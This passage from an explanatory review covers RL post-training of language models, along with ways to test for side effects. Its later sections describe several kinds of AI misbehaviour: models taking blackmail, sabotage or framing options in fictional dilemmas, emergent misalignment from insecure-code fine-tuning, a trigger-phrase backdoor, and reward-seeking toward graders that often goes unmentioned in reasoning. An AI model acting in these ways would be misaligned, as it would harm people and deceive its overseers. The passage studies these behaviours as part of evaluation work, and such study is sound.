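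Two other studies also suggest that the reward has to come from combined tasks. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but almost always failed problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on separate skills may not be enough for the combined task.

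Practice on combined tasks does not always work either. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve chains of three to five arithmetic problems only if their fine-tuning had already included chains of two. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3% on problems that combined four string functions. Fine-tuning on combinations brought it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

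The GRPO formula may reconcile these findings. Yuan's model already solved a few three-function problems before reinforcement learning, and presumably more two-function problems, so some groups contained a success. GRPO has nothing to reward when a model never completes a chain, even if the model can do each step separately.

Some combinations of skills also seem harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked the expressions that models wrote for Countdown in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* Reinforcement learning helped the models solve larger puzzles than they had trained on, using arrangements of operations they had not seen. They mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on expressions nested on the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)). In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to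 write simulations of moving objects and could combine skills they had practised separately, but they scored near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution.

An ability is reasonably called new if the starting model couldn't find solutions within a realistic number of attempts. A strict supporter of the amplification view could reply that every one of these solutions had some tiny probability beforehand, but so does any text a language model can produce. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* gives good evidence of new ability in this practical sense. It describes a Transformer pretrained on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so the researchers knew exactly what it had seen. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

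### Starting before pretraining ends

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied how much pretraining a model needs before reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and applied GRPO to checkpoints from throughout the run. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the model's GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as fine-tuning on written solutions followed by reinforcement learning.

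Pass@32 rose along with the score for one attempt. When the researchers fine-tuned a checkpoint first, reinforcement learning still raised the score for one attempt but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the narrowing in earlier studies comes from fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, because the model has already seen solutions to the training problems and so explores less.

That explanation doesn't fit the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, because they also compared base models with versions trained directly by reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, while Yue's base models sometimes needed hundreds to overtake the trained versions. A simpler explanation is that a model that hasn't finished pretraining has more left to learn. The reported scores, including the 18% figure, also leave out the random seeds that failed to improve at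 all between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining.

On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning helped the early checkpoints less. Pretraining a model with four times as many parameters raised the starting score but not the gain from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining text raised the gain substantially. More attempts per problem did not change the final result.

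Written solutions still helped when there were enough of them. Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on the first attempt when each problem had one written solution. With about 23 different solutions per problem, fine-tuning did better when the model had 8 or 32 attempts, probably because the examples showed methods the model would rarely have found by itself.

### The edge of competence

The most useful experiment for settling the dispute would let researchers control every stage of training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports such an experiment, using artificial word problems. Each problem began as a network of quantities linked by arithmetic operations, which a program turned into a story about, for example, animals in a zoo. The researchers could choose the number of operations, keep the training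 stages separate and check each step of a solution. They counted an answer as correct only if the result and every step were right.

In one experiment, researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied GRPO using 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20 operations.

On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, all four versions improved at pass@1 and none improved at pass@128. The pretrained model could already solve nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, which left little room to improve at pass@128. This matches what Yue found on familiar mathematics tests.

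Longer problems gave a different result. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both for problems of that length and for those with 15 to 20. The gains disappeared when the training problems were already familiar or far too hard. Zhang, Neubig and Yue use the term "edge of competence" for the productive range, where the model usually fails a problem in one attempt but sometimes solves it when given many.

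A developer can find this range by sampling the model's answers. For a model that has practised two-step word problems, Beth's three-step problem might be at the edge of it, while an eight-step problem gives no successes to learn from. The range moves as the model improves, and some problems that were too hard at the start become useful, so the developer should retest the remaining problems from time to time.

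### How much prior exposure transfer needs

The same researchers tested whether reinforcement learning could carry a skill into a new setting. During pretraining, the models saw one kind of story in problems of 2 to 20 operations. They saw a second kind only in two-operation problems, and the researchers varied how common these were. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally, at every problem length.

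The models failed to transfer what they knew when pretraining included none of the second kind, or only 0.1%. With 1%, they learned to solve even 20-operation problems in the new setting, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The pretraining text needed only enough simple problems of the new kind to teach the basic relations, not long ones.

The solutions suggest the models did more than copy. For problems with up to 10 operations, correct solutions usually had a structure similar to those from the familiar kind of story. Solutions to longer problems more often had new structures, especially after more exposure in pretraining.

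In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, one per cent is still about 100 million tokens, and the artificial stories are far more uniform than real writing. The experiment is good evidence that small models need some exposure, but the one per cent figure may not carry over to large models.

### Dividing compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between showing the model more solutions and letting it practise. Zhang, Neubig and Yue estimated the cost of reinforcement learning in mid-training tokens:

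T ≈ (5/3) × N × r × L

N is the number of problems, r is the number of attempts at each problem, and L is the length of each attempt in tokens. With six attempts of 2,048 tokens each, reinforcement learning on one problem takes about as much compute as mid-training on 20,000 tokens.

In one experiment, reinforcement learning received 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training budget and mid-training received the rest. Both stages used problems of 11 to 14 operations. On test problems of the same length, splits that favored mid-training worked best, and the highest pass@1 came from giving reinforcement learning 20%. On problems of 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had included, a larger share of reinforcement learning helped more, but mid-training followed by reinforcement learning still beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points.

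The two methods had equal compute but different information, since mid-training used complete written solutions and reinforcement learning used only checked answers. If a developer already has good solutions to problems at the edge of the model's ability, the result supports using some of the compute to train on them before reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the developer has to factor in the cost of getting them.

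The researchers also tried rewarding correct steps:

R = 0.2 × (reward for the final answer) + 0.8 × (share of steps that are correct)

An attempt at Beth's problem that gets two of the three steps right but the final answer wrong earns about 0.53 instead of zero. An attempt with no correct steps earns nothing, so GRPO can learn from the difference even if every attempt in the group gets the final answer wrong. In the experiments, rewards for steps raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 points on the longest problems and reduced structural errors in the reasoning. This works well when a program has every correct step to compare against. For ordinary word problems, where several routes can be right, checking the steps is much harder than checking the final number.

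### Diagnosing a model before training it

These results suggest that a developer should find out what the model can already do before deciding whether reinforcement learning will help. Qu's procedure for this uses two measurements. Full-solution support is how often the model completes the whole task within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how well it performs each component skill, or primitive, when it doesn't have to choose or combine them.

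1. Collect correct solutions from people, a stronger model or a program, and break each into its component steps. For Beth's problem, these are two multiplications and a division.
2. Sample many answers from the model to estimate pass@k, and read some of the correct ones to make sure that they aren't guesses.
3. Test each step separately, supplying the numbers and naming the operation. Primitive coverage is the lowest success rate among the steps, because one weak skill can spoil the whole solution.
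4. Give the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measure how often it finishes the rest. If it solves the problem unaided 2% of the time, but 70% of the time after reading "4 × 2 = 8 dozen", starting or planning the solution is probably the difficulty.
5. Compare both measurements with thresholds chosen before training.

The two measurements define three regimes:

| Regime | Full solutions | Component skills | What the developer should try |
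|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Found within the sampling budget | Strong | Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers |
| Composition-limited | Rare or absent | Strong | Reinforcement learning if some attempts succeed; otherwise examples of combining skills, easier problems first, or rewards for steps |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or absent | At least one weak or missing | Mid-training or fine-tuning on the missing skill |

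A model could also solve the whole task but fail tests of the task's components. That usually means the model uses a different method, it has memorized the answers, or the component tests are poor.

Qu tried the scheme on a task with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. The problems combined two to four operations and always included both F and G. Qu fine-tuned three small models on different examples, sampled 64 answers to each of 150 test problems, and then gave every version the same 150 GRPO updates. The scores for one attempt, before and after reinforcement learning, were:

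| Fine-tuning examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Among the models that had learned F and G but seen no combinations, only Gemma improved. Like the others, it solved none of the test problems before reinforcement learning, but Qu later found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for it to improve. A small test set can miss such successes, so a developer should measure support on the problems that reinforcement learning will use.

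The results give more support for measuring full solutions than for measuring components. After practising F and 300 combinations, the models still failed almost every separate test of G, but they used G correctly in some complete solutions and improved with reinforcement learning. Classifying them by primitive coverage would have put them in the wrong regime. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that primitive coverage improves on predictions from full-solution support alone. It may still help a developer choose what to teach when no attempt succeeds.

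On grade-school word problems, reinforcement learning usually amplifies an ability that a current base model already has. Olmo 3's smaller base model could solve 97% of GSM8K within 16 attempts, so reinforcement learning would mainly make its first attempt more reliable. To teach a new ability this way, the developer would need harder problems, such as stories with more steps than the model can usually follow, and would have to check that at least a few attempts succeed.

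## Testing for control and side effects

A tutoring company that has trained its model on harder word problems can check the new score in minutes. But the score doesn't show whether the model still gives hints to pupils who ask for them, or whether it has become wordier, ruder or less honest. The company also has to measure how closely the model follows requests and whether behaviours it didn't intend to change have changed.

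### Steering error in two dimensions

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, did both by asking models to rewrite texts. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on several attributes, which makes a text a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Call the original text z₀, the text the user wants z*, and the text the model writes ẑ. Then:

steering error = |z* − ẑ|

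miscalibration = (part of z* − ẑ along the requested change) / |z* − z₀|

orthogonality = (part of z* − ẑ at right angles to the requested change) / |ẑ − z₀|

Miscalibration measures how far the model overshot or undershot the change the user asked for. Orthogonality measures side effects. It is 0 if the text moved only in the requested direction and 1 if all the movement was at right angles to it.

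Suppose a teacher has a passage that scores 0.8 for reading difficulty and 0.7 for formality, and wants an easier version with a difficulty of 0.4 and the same formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.3.

- The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.41.
- The miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because the text is still 0.1 too difficult and the teacher asked for a change of 0.4.
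- The text moved by √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 in total, and 0.4 of that was in formality, so the orthogonality is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

A test of reading difficulty alone would show three-quarters of the requested change and miss the larger change in formality.

Chang and colleagues used four attributes that a program can calculate: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They sampled goals evenly, so that rare requests such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration of 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects, measured as orthogonality, hardly improved with size. The best median orthogonality of any model was 0.718, from Llama 3.3.

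The trouble came partly from models tying reading difficulty to formality. The two can vary separately, since the difficulty score depends on the length of words and sentences and the formality score depends on parts of speech. But when a request mentioned only difficulty, Llama 3.3 also made harder texts more formal. Its median steering error was 0.404 for requests that moved the two attributes in the same direction and 0.535 for requests that moved them in opposite directions.

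Telling a model to change nothing else did not solve the problem. Sampling several rewrites and keeping the best one helped more. The best of four rewrites from the 8-billion-parameter Llama had a lower median error than a single rewrite from GPT-4.1, but each further doubling of the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031. Evidently the Llama model could produce good rewrites but rarely did, as with correct answers from a model that has a low pass@1 and a high pass@100.

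The researchers then trained the same Llama model by reinforcement learning, using only reading difficulty and formality. The average scores were:

| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Original, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to lower steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to lower orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

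The original model's low orthogonality is misleading because the model copied the text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which avoids side effects but doesn't make the requested change. Training against side effects alone made the model much worse at the requested change. A developer therefore has to report both the side effects and how well the model makes the requested change.

Chang and colleagues also report that training almost closed the gap in side effects between same-direction and opposite-direction requests, and they take this as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes separately. I find this less convincing than the fall in steering error, because the gap closed mainly through worse side effects on the easier, same-direction requests. Orthogonality on those requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while on opposite-direction requests it barely changed, from 0.330 to 0.317.

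These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have fewer side effects. The measure works for any attribute that a program or a reliable judge can score. For example, if a teacher asks for a simpler wording of Beth's cookie problem, one dimension could be the share of the original numbers that the new wording keeps.

### Forecasting the side effects of activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it generates text, without changing the weights or the prompt. To get a vector for concise answers, a developer can average the activations on prompts that call for concision and subtract the average on prompts that discourage it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured what else such vectors change by tracking 67 behaviours, from coding habits to refusals, in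 two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B.

About 50 of the behaviours in each model responded reliably to steering. For each of these, the researchers generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths, and another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They measured the size and direction of each side effect by the slope of a behaviour's score against steering strength.

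Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. A typical side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points across the usable range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which steering tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation, or more terse.

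Developers often check for side effects by comparing the directions of two steering vectors, assuming that similar vectors have similar effects. This comparison gives the same result in either order, but side effects can differ depending on which behavior is steered. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The best comparison of this kind explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector that looked unrelated to refusal could still weaken refusals.

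Ong and colleagues' own forecast uses only text from the unsteered model:

predicted effect of steering i on behaviour j = ⟨W vᵢ, rⱼ⟩

Here vᵢ is the steering vector. W is a linear map, fitted to ordinary text, that predicts activations a few layers later from those at the layer where vᵢ is added. rⱼ is a probe that detects behaviour j at the later layer. If applying W to vᵢ gives a vector that points the same way as rⱼ, the method predicts that behaviour j will increase.

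The method predicted the direction correctly 68 to 78% of the time for the tenth of side effects it expected to be largest, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting their size. The average effect of other vectors on the same behaviour better predicted which side effects would be largest, but a developer can calculate that average only after a lot of steering. The forecast is most useful for deciding what to test first. The scores also depend heavily on the judge, since blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of 15 behaviours.

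A developer should try a prompt before activation steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of making two Gemma 2 models express a chosen concept. Any activation-steering method that produced a stronger effect than a good prompt also did more damage on average to fluency, ability and safety. In four languages other than English, the intended effect mostly remained, but with 11 of 13 methods the smaller model's answers followed the instruction less closely than in English. Testing in only one language can therefore underestimate side effects.

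### Narrow training with broad effects

Changing the weights can have stranger side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the security holes. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including dangerous advice and praise for enslaving people, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

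Two controls help to explain why. A model fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved, as did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for a computer security class. The problem therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it, not on the code alone. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model misbehaved when a request contained the phrase and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing.

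Later work supports an explanation based on the characters in pretraining text. This text contains many kinds of speaker, and a model has to represent them to predict it well. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identified a feature in GPT-4o's activations that was associated with morally dubious characters and became more active after this kind of fine-tuning. Strengthening the feature made a normal model give misaligned responses, and suppressing it made a misaligned model give fewer of them. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples also largely reversed the misalignment. Fine-tuning here resembles putting examples in a prompt, from which a model infers its task, except that the effect of fine-tuning lasts.

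Emergent misalignment can occur in small models and after small changes. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced it by fine-tuning a 500-million-parameter model on harmful medical advice, and in a larger model by training a single rank-1 adapter. With better datasets, up to 40% of answers were misaligned. A tutoring company that fine-tunes a model on pupils' wrong solutions, to imitate common mistakes, should make clear in the examples that someone asked for a mistake, and should test the model on more than arithmetic.

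### Training that stays too narrow

Developers who train a model to behave well often have the opposite problem, because the improvement doesn't spread far enough. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They fine-tuned the model on different datasets and measured how often it took the bad option:

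| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Bad option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with the bad option refused | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because thousands of examples of the right choice, in situations very like the test, made only a small difference. Answers that discussed the ethics worked much better. The advice data, despite having 1/28 as much text, worked as well as the largest set of near-copies of the test situations, even though it contained only conversations in which the user had to decide and the model only gave advice.

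In the last step of preparing the advice data, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, so the data's format alone wasn't enough to produce the improvement.

Another weakness of the near-copies was that, unlike the advice data, they did not improve behaviour in separate automated audits, even though they lowered the rate on the test. A developer who had trained on near-copies and checked only the original test would have thought the problem was solved. Anthropic had used near-copies to train an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successors.

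Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Training on a large set of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results suggest that part of the original problem came from pretraining. When the safety examples didn't cover a situation, the model may have fallen back on how AIs behave in fiction. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

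Examples of good behaviour usually fit several rules, as the letter-counting examples did, and earlier training influences which rule a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different principles and then gave both identical alignment fine-tuning. The two models ended up with different values.

These results don't show that broad improvement is routine. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with older models, and a score of zero on their dilemmas is weak evidence about situations the tests don't include. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey starts from experience with newer models rather than a controlled comparison,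 but the two accounts are compatible. Some datasets generalize well, and developers can't yet reliably predict which ones will without testing.

### Models that side with the grader

A model can also succeed on every training example and still learn the wrong goal. A model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is a high score from its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards help. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what a model believes about the grader.

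Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, a grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task. The researchers trained the beliefs into the weights because a model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt, or recognize them as a test.

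They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly followed the preferences attributed to the grader, whereas a model that followed its leaders would have shown a negative difference. On 14 coding tests, where the documents described preferences about style, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, although the trend varied between tests. The influence of other authorities changed comparatively little.

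At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before, probably because both repeatedly mentioned honesty. Comparing the copies is essential because anyone who tested only one copy, before and after, would have mistaken this drop for a response to the grader.

The researchers also compared OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. Training a model to exploit a flawed checker may therefore make it more responsive to graders in general.

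OpenAI trained o3 further before releasing it, so these results don't describe the released model. They also may not hold for every model. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. One small replication can't explain the difference, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks always has this effect.

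Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking, because tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many kinds of task. If they are right, more varied training may strengthen reward-seeking even with the same compute. In a simplified example, suppose a model gets 1,000 updates. If they all come from one kind of task, all 1,000 can reinforce a trick that works only there. If they come from 100 kinds of task, only about ten can reinforce each such trick, but all 1,000 can still reinforce working out what the grader checks and providing it, as long as practice on one task carries over to others.

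This possibility complicates the usual advice to train on varied data. Kutasov and colleagues found that behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster when they added descriptions of unused tools and more varied instructions to safety training. But variety may also strengthen whatever is rewarded across all the tasks, which could include predicting the grader, since every graded task has one. Adding tasks where the grader and the developer seem to disagree may not help much, because a model that predicts the grader correctly still gets full marks.

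Reading a model's reasoning catches only some reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal it, two o3 checkpoints acted to please the grader in 39 to 42% of transcripts but mentioned the grader in only 30 to 32%. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a transcript that shows no reward-seeking is becoming weaker evidence that the model isn't seeking reward.

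### A checklist of measurements

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, show how several checks can fit together. They had AI agents develop fixes for ten problems, including deception and flattery. They tested the best fixes on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long conversations and on larger models, and checked that general ability had survived. For the tutoring model, a similar set of measurements would be:

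1. The target score before and after the change, on word problems that played no part in training or in choosing the prompt or checkpoint. If the score is low, subtask tests like Everitt and colleagues' can show whether the model is leaving ability unused.
2. Compliance with opposite requests, with separate scores for requests for the answer and requests for a hint.
3. Miscalibration and orthogonality on attributes such as length, reading level and tone, including requests for unusual combinations, such as a longer explanation in simpler words.
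4. Scores on other abilities, one by one, starting with those closest to the target.
5. Answers to open questions unrelated to arithmetic, in several languages, both in the format of the training examples and outside it.
6. Behaviour in situations that call for the same principle but look nothing like the training data. A model trained to withhold answers from pupils might, for instance, have to decide whether to withhold a test's answer key from someone posing as a teacher.
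7. After reinforcement learning, the difference between two copies with opposite beliefs about whether the grader prefers hints or answers.
8. The same measurements after a dummy intervention, such as a random steering vector or fine-tuning on unrelated text, and over several random seeds, to show how much the scores move by chance.
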